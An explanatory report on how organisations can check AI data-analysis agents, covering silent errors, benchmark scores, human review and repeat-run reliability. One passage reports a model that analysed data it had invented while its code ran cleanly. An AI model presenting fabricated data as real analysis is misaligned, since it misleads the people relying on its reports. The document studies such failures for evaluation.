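# What organisations should verify before relying on AI models for data science work

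## How AI models do data science work and where people check it

Data science turns collected data into findings that people can use to make decisions. For example, a retailer that wants to know whether a summer campaign raised sales needs someone to find the right records, clean them, analyse them and report an answer. Human analysts used to do this by writing queries and scripts, but since the early 2020s AI models have taken over a growing part of the job. Here, an AI model means a large language model that takes a request in ordinary language and returns text or code. When it is connected to an organisation's data and to tools for running code, it becomes a data analysis agent, which writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides on its next step.

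OpenAI built such an agent for its own staff. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how it answers questions from a data platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users. The paper is a company's account of its own tool and gives no error rates, but it is unusually specific about how the agent works and what goes wrong in data work generally.

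### The stages of a project

Many descriptions of data science go back to CRISP-DM, the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, a guide from 2000 that splits a project into business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Measuring Data Science Automation*, a survey of tests for AI models in this field, keep those six stages and add ten further activities, such as looking for new data sources, because real projects rarely run in a straight line. Rahman, Bhuiyan and Islam (2025), in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents*, divide the process into six somewhat different stages and include monitoring after delivery. The exact division matters less than what can go wrong along the way, and the retailer's question illustrates most of these problems.

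Someone first has to frame the question. "Did the campaign raise sales?" leaves open whether sales means revenue or units, which shops count, and what the comparison is. If any of these is chosen wrongly, even a correct analysis answers a different question. In *OGDA*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2026) studied their agent, which works across large collections of files, and assigned a main cause to each question on which it lost marks. On KramaBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) built from real data files, the most common cause was misreading the task, which meant using a population, period or definition other than the intended one.

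The next step is finding the data. One OpenAI employee complained to Xu and colleagues about the number of near-identical tables, only some of which include logged-out users. Choosing the wrong table makes every later figure wrong. The data may also need cleaning, because it can have missing values, duplicates, mixed units or headers that start on the fifth row. *DataSage* (2025), a paper on automated insight-finding, describes an earlier agent failing on a question almost identical to the retailer's. The sales table stored dates as text and the marketing table stored them as date objects, so nothing matched when the agent joined the tables on date. An empty result like this can lead to a finding that the campaign had no impact.

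Exploration means looking at counts and charts before trusting them. When a user asked OpenAI's agent why use of one product feature had dipped in December, the agent traced the dip to a logging fault that had begun in mid-November. An analyst who skipped this stage might have tried to explain the dip as a real change in use, when it was mainly a recording error.

In modelling, the analyst picks a calculation, such as a comparison of averages, a regression or a forecast. For this stage, Zhang and colleagues list wrong filters, wrong groupings, steps in the wrong order and unsuitable statistical tests. An agent can make any of these errors even after it has understood the question and found the right data. Good programmers can still make statistical mistakes or lack specialist knowledge, and *DSGym* (2026), a framework for testing data science agents, separates both problems from programming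 errors.

A correct number can still be misinterpreted, as when a rise in July sales is treated as new although sales may rise every July. The report can also contain a wrong unit or a conclusion broader than the analysis supports. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts general-purpose agents, whose errors typically stay within one output, with data agents, whose errors can pass unnoticed into later work that relies on their output. An error in the retailer's sales table, for example, could make next year's marketing budget wrong too.

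### How an agent answers a request

A plain AI model can write a query for someone else to run. An agent runs the query itself, and the output goes back to the model as new text to work from. The loop goes roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the request and fills in what it leaves out. OpenAI's agent asks the user to clarify, but if no reply comes it proceeds on a default. For a question about business growth with no dates, that may be the last seven days or the last 30.
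2. It searches for relevant tables or files, reads any descriptions of them and looks at some rows.
3. It writes code, usually in Python or in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.
4. It runs the code and reads what comes back, which may be a number, a few rows or an error message.
5. If the output looks wrong, it changes the code, or goes back to look for other data, and tries again.
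6. It writes up the answer, sometimes with a chart and a list of the assumptions it made.

Zhang and colleagues print a condensed record of one run. The agent was asked how much calcium a sediment core contained where its dust reading was lowest, with ties broken by the lowest value of a "wet-dry index". It found the spreadsheet, read the first ten rows and picked three columns. Two rows tied for lowest dust, so it broke the tie using the column it took to be the index and got an answer of 197,141 parts per million.

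That column contained ages. The spreadsheet had several blocks of measurements side by side, each with its own age column, and the agent had selected the column just before the index. In the next step it identified the mistake, printed all 30 column headers, chose again and got the correct answer, 207,879.

The two answers differ by about five per cent. The code ran without errors both times, and a reader shown only the first figure, 197,141, would have had little reason to doubt it. The agent corrected its own mistake, but this is weak evidence that agents generally do so, because this one had also received a note from an earlier inspection of the same file, warning that several columns shared the name of the age column. Without the note, the agent might have kept its first answer, though Zhang and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the note alone prompted the correction.

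An agent's ability to correct itself depends on something looking odd. Xu and colleagues give the example of a query that returns zero rows because of a bad join or filter, which prompts their agent to investigate. A faulty query that returns a believable number doesn't prompt the agent to check it. The agent also reads mostly previews and summaries, and a value missing from a preview may still be further down the table. In a very large collection of files, the record of everything the agent has looked at can fill its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Zhang and colleagues report that the agent's reasoning gets worse as the window fills.

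### A tidy table with a false answer

A silent error is a wrong result that looks normal and comes with no error message or warning. A small invented example shows how easily one can occur.

A firm has three orders: £500 from Ash, £400 from Birch and £100 from Cole. A separate contacts table gives each customer's region and the name of a person to call. Ash and Cole are in the North, Birch is in the South. A manager asks which region brings in more money, and the agent writes this:

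```
SELECT region, SUM(amount)
FROM orders JOIN contacts USING (customer)
GROUP BY region;
```

The query is valid and looks sensible. But Birch has two contacts, so the join produces two rows for Birch's single order:

| Order | Customer | Amount | Region | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | £500 | North | Ali |
| 2 | Birch | £400 | South | Bose |
| 2 | Birch | £400 | South | Byrne |
| 3 | Cole | £100 | North | Chen |

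The manager sees only the two totals without this table, South £800 and North £600, so she concludes that the South is ahead. The true totals are £400 for the South and £600 for the North. If Cole had been missing from the contacts table, the same query would have dropped Cole's order and put the North at £500, again without any message.

Someone who knows to look can easily find either mistake. The orders add up to £1,000 but the answer adds up to £1,400, and three orders became four rows. However, the two-line answer gives a manager no reason to compare these figures, and a manager who does not know that the contacts table exists cannot do so.

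*Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes similar errors in real cases. In one, an agent was asked to put two top-five rankings side by side. It merged them without specifying which rows matched, which paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and produced a well-formed table of 25 rows. In another, a join silently lost a whole year of data. In the paper's audit, such results made up about seven in ten of the runs in which one existing agent scored zero. Yan and colleagues built a system that rejects some of these operations before they run, such as a merge with no pairing rule, or a filter for "United States" on a column that contains only "USA" and "Canada". The system reduced silent errors but did not eliminate them, and it still leaves the agent to judge whether the analysis answers the question.

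Sometimes an agent's error is partly the fault of the data service it queries. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 online data services that programs can query. Ten of them ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the count for the entire collection, with no warning and a normal success code. In the worst case, the count was 691 times too large. An agent that gets a filter's name slightly wrong may therefore report the total for the entire collection as the total for the group it was asked about.

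So the fact that code ran is weak evidence that the analysis is correct. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long analyses, the instructions for diagnosing wrong answers warn against relying on the software's own success flag, because a run flagged as successful can still contain errors of meaning.

### Who checks, and when

Organisations use AI models for analysis in broadly three ways. A person can do the analysis with AI help, asking for a query or a chart and deciding what to do with it. An agent can do the whole analysis and a person can review it. Or someone can act on the agent's result without any review.

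Testini and colleagues describe levels of autonomy that match these fairly well. They build on *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025), which grades an agent partly by whether it consults a person at every step, only at the end, or never. Testini and colleagues add a lower level, at which a person gives an assistant one specific task and keeps control of the rest.

| Arrangement | Level of autonomy | Where a person can catch a mistake |
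|---|---|---|
| A person does the analysis with AI help | The person assigns single tasks, or the agent consults at every step | At each step, before the next one builds on it |
| An agent does the analysis and a person reviews it | The agent consults at the end | In the finished result, and in the code and intermediate output if the reviewer opens them |
| Someone uses the result unreviewed | The agent never consults | Only after the decision, if at all |

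In the Birch case, a person working step by step would have had the four-row table on screen, but someone reviewing the work at the end gets two lines and has to look for the rest.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a weak one run alone. This seems right, so organisations will not necessarily move down this table as models improve, although the six-level scale used by Luo and colleagues reads a little like that. At L1 people run and verify everything the model suggests, at L3 they supervise an agent that plans and runs the whole workflow, and at L4 the agent is reliable enough to work without supervision. In February 2026 Luo and colleagues still counted L3 as a research frontier and L4 as a vision.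 Even without an L4 agent, an organisation can end up with unreviewed results if a busy reviewer stops opening the code.

Software defaults push in that direction too. Cihon and colleagues inspected the code of ten open-source applications built on AutoGen, a popular toolkit for making agents, and rated seven as never consulting the user. This is a small, early sample. The researchers also point out that a system can consult a person at one point while running many sub-agents that never do, so a "human in the loop" on a product sheet may cover only a small part of the work.

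A cautious organisation probably wants the arrangement in the middle row of the table, which researchers have tested least. Testini and colleagues found that most tests examine either an assistant answering isolated requests or an agent working alone. Only three of the agent tests in their survey involved any collaboration with a user, and in all three another AI model played the user. Published scores therefore usually measure a model's work without human review.

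### Evaluation, verification and oversight

Evaluation means testing a model on a set of tasks before use to estimate how well it will do, while verification means checking a particular analysis before anyone acts on it. OpenAI does both with its agent. For evaluation, staff write questions together with SQL queries that give the known correct results, compare the agent's output with those results, and repeat the tests as the agent changes. For verification, the agent lists its assumptions and steps beside each answer and links to the underlying query results so that the user can inspect them. An agent that scores well on the test questions can still get a particular revenue figure wrong, and one correct figure is little evidence that the agent is reliable in general.

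Official definitions of verification vary. *Terms and definitions*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, counts verification as one part of evaluation. *Quality assurance*, a guide for UK government analysts, uses the term more narrowly, for checking that an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, and uses validation for checking that it suits its purpose. Verification in the wide sense has to include both, because an error-free analysis of revenue can still be useless to a manager who needed profit.

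Human oversight means people with the knowledge, time and authority to check, correct or stop what the model does. A named reviewer may lack all three. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's AI data agent, built by two engineers, now serves 4,000 employees*, non-technical staff at OpenAI can now run their own analyses, though they may not know how the company's tables are organised. They can follow the link to the query but may not notice if it counts a customer twice. Xu and colleagues show one SQL statement of more than 180 lines and comment that it is hard to know whether it joins the right tables. A thorough check also takes up some of the two to four hours that the team estimated the agent saves per query.

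Government analysts divided this work into stages and roles before AI agents arrived. The UK's *GovS 010* (2025), a standard for government analysis, sets out stages from scoping and design through conducting and checking to delivery and sign-off. Its companion guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), has four roles, which *Frequently Asked Questions*, a help page for analysts, lists as commissioner, analyst, assurer and approver. An agent can do much of the analyst's work, but someone still has to know what the question was for, check the answer and take responsibility for using it. In a company where staff put questions straight to an agent, one person may hold all three of those other roles without realising it.

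The share of wrong analyses that pass review depends on both how often the model is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewer catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 20 analyses in 100 wrong and the reviewer catches half of those. If she rejects no good work, she passes 90 analyses, of which ten, or one in nine, are wrong. Both rates will change with the type of work. For example, a duplicated order and a mistaken claim about cause are not equally easy to spot. An organisation deciding whether to rely on a result therefore needs to know how often the model fails at that type of task, whether such failures would be visible, and which of them the reviewer would catch.

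## Benchmark results across models and task types

Published benchmarks are the cheapest evidence of how often a model fails, because someone else has already written the tasks and paid for the runs. Scores vary widely by model and by benchmark. In one test from autumn 2026, models' average scores on the same assignment ranged from 4 to 93 per cent. The model that scored 93 per cent fully solved only about a third of the tasks in another benchmark that autumn.

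### Seven models, one student assignment

*Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, February 2026) tests seven models on an assignment from an undergraduate course at the University of Toronto. Students choose a dataset from the city's open data site, download and clean it, write tests for it, draw charts, and write a short paper on their findings. Anyone who runs their code should get the same result.

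Forty students agreed to let the researchers use their finished projects. Two people marked each project against a 45-point rubric with 17 categories and settled their disagreements by discussion. Hughes and Alexander then adjusted an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares the outputs of AI models, until its totals came within 10 per cent of the human ones. The judge was built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

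Each model produced five projects, and the grader marked each one three times. The models had more help than the students. They chose from three datasets instead of the whole site, because in earlier attempts they often got stuck choosing, and they worked through nine separate steps. When a step failed, the software sent the model the error message and prompted it to try again.

| Model | Developer | Average score | Retries | Cost of five projects |
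|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 85% | 5 | $4.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 82% | 5 | $1.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 78% | 7 | $0.39 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 70% | 8 | $1.73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 59% | 22 | $3.31 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 51% | 24 | $0.32 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 32% | 6 | $1.06 |

Three of the models scored roughly as well as a good undergraduate, who gets about 80 per cent. Even excluding GPT-4o, which was already an old model, the scores range from 51 to 85 per cent. If a firm tells its analysts to "use AI" without naming a model, they could end up using one that scores anywhere in that range.

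The models did best where they could follow a template. Many got full or nearly full marks for the paper's title, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.93 out of 3 for its data tests. Abstracts were harder, despite running to only about four sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.80 out of 4 and Llama 4 got 2. Most models also did poorly at explaining measurement, which is how something in the world becomes an entry in a dataset. One of the three datasets covered deaths of people experiencing homelessness, and a good answer there would explain who reports a death and how anyone establishes that the person was homeless. Citations often went wrong too, and several papers printed "matplotlib2023?" instead of a software reference.

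According to Hughes and Alexander, the weaker papers were not badly written and used the right words, but they conveyed little information and tended not to explain their choice of variables. For a business, a weak account of measurement is more serious than a broken citation, because a manager who doesn't know what each row represents can't tell whether a total of rows answers her question.

Hughes and Alexander used a small sample of five projects per model, ran no statistical tests, and call their ranking indicative. All the data came from one city, and the rubric reflects what a university wants from a paper. The grader, Claude, also comes from the same company as the winning model. As a check, the researchers had GPT-5.2 mark the student projects too. The two graders mostly agreed on which projects were better, but Claude gave an average of 25.4 points and GPT-5.2 gave 20.3. That difference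 is 11 percentage points, while only seven points separate first place from third in the table. The order of the top three therefore means little, but the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 is probably too large for the choice of grader to explain.

A bigger problem for an organisation is that the rubric has no category for comparing the paper's numbers with a known correct answer. An analysis that got the total wrong by counting Birch's order twice could still have a good title, thorough documentation and a thoughtful discussion.

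### Scores by type of work

The Toronto rubric divides a project by the parts of a paper. Other benchmarks divide the work by task type, such as forecasting or database queries, each of which can go wrong in its own way.

*DSAEval* (2026), from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, has 641 problems on 285 datasets. Its developers collected worked examples from textbooks and from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. They used AI models to turn these into questions with reference answers, then discarded almost three-quarters of the questions as unclear, unusable or wrong. Thirteen models attempted the remaining problems, running code as they worked, and two LLM judges scored their reasoning, code and results out of ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 8.16, and Ministral-3-14B, a small model from Mistral, scored lowest, at 5.18.

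The models were strongest on tabular data. The leading models scored close to 8.3 on general data analysis and business analytics, while the averages across all models were lower for images (6.31) and text (6.25). Among the stages of work, the models were good at loading and preparing data, and worst at forecasting (6.03) and at training and tuning predictive models (6.49). Because 79 per cent of the benchmark's data is tabular, the overall scores mostly reflect work the models do well.

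Under the judges' instructions, a result that matches the reference gets 5 or 6, and only a clearly better one gets 9 or 10, so these marks are not percentages of correct answers. Mistakes in the questions may also explain some of the weakness in forecasting. One problem asks for a model trained on the first 5,000 readings from a wind turbine and tested on readings 1,000 to 1,014, which lie inside the training data. An AI model that used those readings got figures far from the reference answer and received 2 out of 10 for its result. This one example doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but it is a reason not to read too much into the exact figure of 6.03.

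*DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, August 2026) used stricter marking. Four experts wrote 275 tasks, and a program checks the finished files for each task against the expected answer, with some help from an LLM judge on about a tenth of the tasks. The agent works on an ordinary desktop computer. It sees screenshots, in some runs with a text description of the buttons and windows, and has 15 mouse or keyboard actions to finish each task. Of the 15 models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 56.7 per cent of the tasks, followed by GPT-5 at 29.8 per cent. No open-source model got above 1 per cent. Three people who did the same tasks averaged 85.1 per cent.

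| Type of task | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating and tuning models | 67% | 83% |
| Exploring data | 65% | 91% |
| Creating new variables | 57% | 92% |
| Finding and loading data | 48% | 74% |
| Building models | 46% | 73% |
| Charts and reports | 42% | 79% |

The top row offers limited reassurance, because the published scores for that task type are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests that it contains only a dozen tasks. People too found model building and data loading harder than exploration, so some of the difficulty lies in the tasks and not in a special weakness of AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse on longer tasks, completing 87 per cent of the easy ones, which take one or two steps, and 49 per cent of the hard ones, which mostly take five or more.

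Many of the failures had little to do with data science. The open-source models failed almost entirely because they could not match their actions to what was on the screen. Agents that run code directly avoid this problem, so the benchmark probably understates what these models can do in that setting. Still, the stronger models also made mistakes in code and reasoning. In a separate test, raising the limit from 15 actions to 50 increased success only from 24.5 to 25.8 per cent.

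In both DSAEval and DSAgentBench, building a predictive model is harder for agents than exploring a table. Agents load data well in DSAEval but poorly in DSAgentBench, probably because DSAEval provides the files, while DSAgentBench sometimes requires agents to fetch them from a website or database. Two benchmarks can use the same category name for quite different tasks, so a buyer should look at the example tasks before relying on a category score.

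### AI alone against experts with AI

In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) compared AI working alone with people who were free to use AI. They ran a ten-day competition in October 2025 with 80 people in 29 teams. The 17 challenges came from six industries and all involved prediction or ranking, such as which patients would return to hospital or how long food would keep. The organisers generated the data and put some of the useful information into photographs, PDFs or other extra files, so that a standard method applied to the main table would do badly.

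After the competition, AI systems attempted the challenges as if they were contestants. Five models each wrote a single script per challenge. Three agent tools, all running Claude Opus 4.7, had ten minutes per challenge to write, run and improve code.

If *n* teams enter a challenge, the team ranked *r* scores (*n* + 1 − *r*) / *n*, so the winner gets 1 and the last team gets 1/*n*. A team that doesn't enter gets 0. The overall score is the average of the six industry scores, each of which is the average of a team's challenge scores in that industry.

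| Entrant | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Best human team, free to use AI | 0.860 |
| MorphMind (agent tool) | 0.510 |
| Claude Code (agent tool) | 0.458 |
| GPT-5.5, one script | 0.415 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one script | 0.391 |
| Julius AI (agent tool) | 0.382 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, one script | 0.325 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one script | 0.216 |
| GPT-4o, one script | 0.183 |
| Median human team | 0.156 |

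MorphMind would have come ninth in the competition. Every AI entry beat the median team, but this is a weak result because teams scored zero for each challenge they skipped. The best team had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge, so its lead can't be attributed to expertise alone. Luo and colleagues conclude that people with AI outperform either people or AI alone, but the competition had no group of people working without AI, so it can't support the comparison with people alone.

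The teams' own reports are more useful here, although they are recollections, not experiments. Several of the strongest teams said they diagnosed a model's problems themselves and then had the AI write the fix. In the healthcare challenges, some participants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges, which the data alone would not have revealed. Others found that complicated methods suggested by the AI made their predictions worse. A reviewer would need the same knowledge of the field to notice such problems in an agent's work.

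Scores varied widely between challenges, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.5 scored 0.933 on predicting the shelf life of food, near the top of the field, but close to zero on several other challenges. Julius AI scored zero on shelf life and 0.786 on sorting insurance claims by complexity. On challenges that came with PDFs, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.040.

### When a newer or larger model does worse

Gemini 3 Pro is larger and more expensive than Gemini 3 Flash, but it scored 59 per cent in the Toronto test, while Flash scored 78. Pro also needed 22 retries to complete the 45 steps (five projects of nine steps each), compared with seven for Flash. Hughes and Alexander suggest that Pro's many failed attempts may have lowered the quality of its work. This is plausible, since each step builds on the ones before it and a poor fix early on could weaken the rest of the project.

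However, GPT-4o needed only six retries and came last, so few retries don't guarantee good work. The retries could also be a symptom of some other weakness. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, got no marks for cross-references, although the instructions pointed to worked examples. Hughes and Alexander did not test their explanation, and with five projects per model, some of the gap may be due to chance.

When a developer calls one model better than another, this usually means better on average, and the better model can still do worse on particular tasks. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), four agents tried to improve on baseline results in 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average improvement, 10.4 per cent against 9.6 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Sonnet was the best agent on nine of the benchmarks and Opus on six. Newer versions don't always score higher either.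 In *DSArena* (2026), a ranking based on human preferences, Claude Opus 4.8 has almost exactly the same rating as the older Opus 4.6 in its thinking mode.

Performance also depends on the software around the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first of 13 in *DSAEval*, where it could run code directly. In DSAgentBench, where it had to use a mouse and keyboard, it completed 9 per cent of the tasks, while the much older GPT-4o completed 25 per cent. In AgentDS, the three agent tools used the same model but scored between 0.382 and 0.510. Julius AI, a product made for data analysis, did no better than the bare model writing one script. An organisation buying a data analysis agent should therefore look for tests of the whole product rather than rely on results for the model inside it.

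### Models current in late 2026

Newer versions have since replaced the leading models in all four benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 led the Toronto table in February, but by September Anthropic had reached Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, which led *DSAEval* and DSAgentBench, are also out of date, as are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from AgentDS.

*Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) reports a harder version of the Toronto exercise, run at the end of September. The models could choose almost any dataset and worked as agents, with 40 minutes and 60 tool calls (requests to run a command or open a file) for the first version. A separate program then ran each project from scratch in a clean environment. AI graders marked it against a 26-item rubric and sent back comments, and the model revised its work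 twice. Each model wrote 21 projects. The scores below are averages from the six models that did not write the project.

| Model | Projects that ran first time | First score | Score after two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 of 21 | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 21 of 21 | 90% | 93% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 of 21 | 77% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11 of 21 | 63% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 of 21 | 62% | 71% |
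| GLM-5.3 Flash | 1 of 21 | 14% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 of 21 | 4% | 45% |

The range of scores is wider than it was in February, partly because the rubric gives zero overall for certain breaches. That rule matters because code can run without errors on made-up data. Eighteen of the 21 first projects by Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and cheaper model, ran without errors, but 15 of the 21 got zero because they analysed data the model had invented. With extra time but no comments, it reached only 8 per cent after two revisions, and it needed a reviewer to point out that the data was invented. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached 81 per cent without comments, so most of its gain came from having more time to work.

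The list of weaknesses from February is also already out of date. On its first attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 got 99 per cent of the marks for measurement and 96 per cent for its abstracts. The rubric and graders are different, so these scores do not directly measure progress, but the best models now get close to full marks in these categories. High marks in them are still weak evidence that the analysis is right. When Alexander planted a wrong headline result in one good project, the project's average mark fell only from 95 to 92.

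*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the company TextQL, simulates a food delivery business in New York with 81 million orders. The business's records are stored in 235 tables, laid out like a large company's accounting system. The agent has to find the data it needs and then act on it, for example by banning fraudulent accounts, dividing a bonus budget or filing a forecast. Because the business is simulated, the agent's work can be checked against what actually happened in the simulation, including fraud that the simulated company never detected.

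The benchmark tested 14 models available in September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 again did best, averaging 59.5 out of 100 and scoring at least 95 on 34.8 per cent of the 210 tasks. Nine of the 14 models averaged below 35. The models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective, errors similar to the misread questions in KramaBench.

In one forecasting task, for example, the agent is given records up to 30 April and must predict a figure for May. The plausible guess of repeating April's $1.44 million misses by $1.41 million and scores −1 out of 100. The reference solution, which scores 94, reads six of the 235 tables to work out a minimum-pay rule that the forecast depends on.

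Claude Opus 5.5 scored 93 per cent on a student project and fully solved about a third of the tasks in a simulated company. The two results use different scales and measure different work. In the student project, the model picks its own question and data, and six datasets accounted for 72 of the 136 final projects that downloaded any. In the simulated company, the data is fixed, and the agent has to find the part that answers an employee's question. Database queries look nearly solved on public tests but may be harder in this setting. The best score on Spider 2.0-Snow, a well-known query benchmark, has risen from 23.8 per cent at its release to 96.7 per cent (Tomitsuka et al.).

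A real company's data might be even harder to work with, because the simulated records contain no outdated tables or contradictory figures. The consultants who advised on the design called this the most important difference from their clients' systems. However, many companies have documentation and agreed definitions that they can give an agent, which might make the work easier. Tomitsuka and colleagues chose not to provide any.

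### Using the scores to make a shortlist

Benchmarks are good for ruling models out but much less useful for choosing between the leaders. A model that produces one working project in 21 attempts is unlikely to suit an organisation that wants routine reports, and no plausible disagreement between graders would change that. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, however, finished one point apart in the September test, and Alexander left out Anthropic's Fable, OpenAI's Astra and Google's Argon because they cost too much to run. A sensible shortlist would include both leaders and perhaps a cheaper model. GPT-6 Luna scored 87 per cent, and a project cost about 9 cents to write and revise twice, compared with about $3.24 for Claude Opus 5.5.

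The scores also suggest testing most carefully on forecasting, model building, and work with images or documents, where agents do poorly in more than one benchmark. Long tasks and tasks in which the agent must find the right data itself need the same care. Exploring a single clean table is safer, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed about a third of the time on such tasks in DSAgentBench.

Benchmark scores can't be used directly in the earlier calculation of how many wrong analyses get past a reviewer. The rubric behind Claude Opus 5.5's 93 per cent mostly rewards completeness and presentation, so the score doesn't mean that seven analyses in 100 are wrong. The 34.8 per cent figure counts only full solutions, and many of the other attempts earned partial marks, so the figure doesn't mean that the rest are useless. Neither figure includes the effect of a reviewer or separates obvious errors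 from silent ones. An organisation that wants to know how often a model gets its revenue figures wrong has to test the model on its own tables, using its own definition of revenue.

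## The same task run many times

A benchmark score usually averages over many tasks, and sometimes over several runs of each, but someone who asks an agent for last month's revenue gets one run. They can't tell from the benchmark score or the answer whether a second run would have given a different figure.

### Why identical requests give different analyses

An AI model writes its output one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how likely every possible continuation is and picks one, partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the model should always pick the most likely continuation, but the output can still vary, partly because tiny rounding differences on the provider's computers can change which one ranks first when two are almost equally likely. A small early difference can affect the rest of an agent's analysis. For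 example, if the agent drops the rows with no date in one run, every later step in that run works on a smaller table.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured the effect on a job that a junior analyst might do. The models had to combine 12 yearly files of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, find the people who had been reappointed, and calculate a reappointment rate for each department and year. They then had to fit a regression of that rate on the number of appointments and draw a chart. Six models were tested at up to four temperatures and with two ways of giving the instructions, with ten runs of each combination and 480 in total.

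The code nearly always produced files of the right form, but the numbers often differed between runs, even at temperature zero. They matched a human analyst's figures least often when the models identified and summarised reappointments. The instructions, like most real requests, didn't say how to sort the records, break ties or treat a missing department name. The models' choices on these points affected the regression, and its slope varied in size and even in sign. Most runs agreed with the human analyst that there was no statistically significant relationship, but a few could lead a reader to conclude there was one.

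The slopes also fell into clusters, which suggests that the models were analysing the data in a few distinct ways. It is therefore more useful to find out which choice separates the clusters than to average several runs, since a figure halfway between two clusters may not correspond to any sensible analysis.

Cui and Alexander used one task and one dataset, and their models wrote code without seeing its output. An agent that can inspect its tables might make some of these choices more consistently, but it also has more steps at which runs can diverge.

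### Measuring reliability

Reliability here means how consistently a model performs well when it repeats the same task. Suppose one agent scores 80 out of 100 on each of five runs, while another scores 100 four times and zero once. Both average 80, but the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean, is 0 for the first agent and 40 / 80 = 0.5 for the second.

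When each run is either right or wrong, a more natural measure is pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced it as a counterpart to pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Pass@k is often good enough for programmers, who can use tests to find the one program that works, but a manager with five different revenue figures usually has no test to show which one is right.

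If each run succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then pass^k is *p* to the power *k*. For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the probability that all five of five runs are right is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. So there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of five monthly reports is wrong.

To estimate pass^k for a task, a tester runs it *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and works out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contain no failure:

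pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With nine successes in ten runs, half of all groups of five avoid the one failure, so the estimate is 0.5. With so few runs, raising the observed 0.9 to the fifth power would give too high an estimate on average. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the formula requires earlier runs to leave nothing behind that affects later ones, such as a cleaned table that the agent saves and finds again in the next run.

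The figure of 59 per cent also depends on every task being equally hard for the model. If a model instead always solved nine tasks in ten and never solved the tenth, its average and its pass^5 would both be 90 per cent. Real models fall somewhere between these two extremes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial audit work, ran its tasks eight times. The last column of the table below shows what the simple formula would predict from the average.

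| Model | Success in a single run | Success in all eight runs | Prediction if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% | under 0.1% |

Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same average success rate, but they would be very different to work with. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 18 per cent of the tasks every time and succeeded in about one in eight attempts on the rest, while there were almost no tasks that Kimi K3 solved every time. An organisation could find out which tasks Gemini 3.8 Flash handles dependably and use it only for those.

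A model's ranking can also depend on whether it is judged on average success or consistency. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58 per cent, but second on the share of tasks solved all 20 times, at 47 per cent. Kimi K3 solved 94 per cent of the tasks at least once and 18 per cent every time.

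A low pass^k can mean that a model is erratic or that it makes the same mistake every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test on medical records, therefore also reports how often all the runs agree, whether they are right or wrong. Subtracting pass^k from that rate gives the share of cases in which every run gave the same wrong answer, which rerunning an analysis can't expose.

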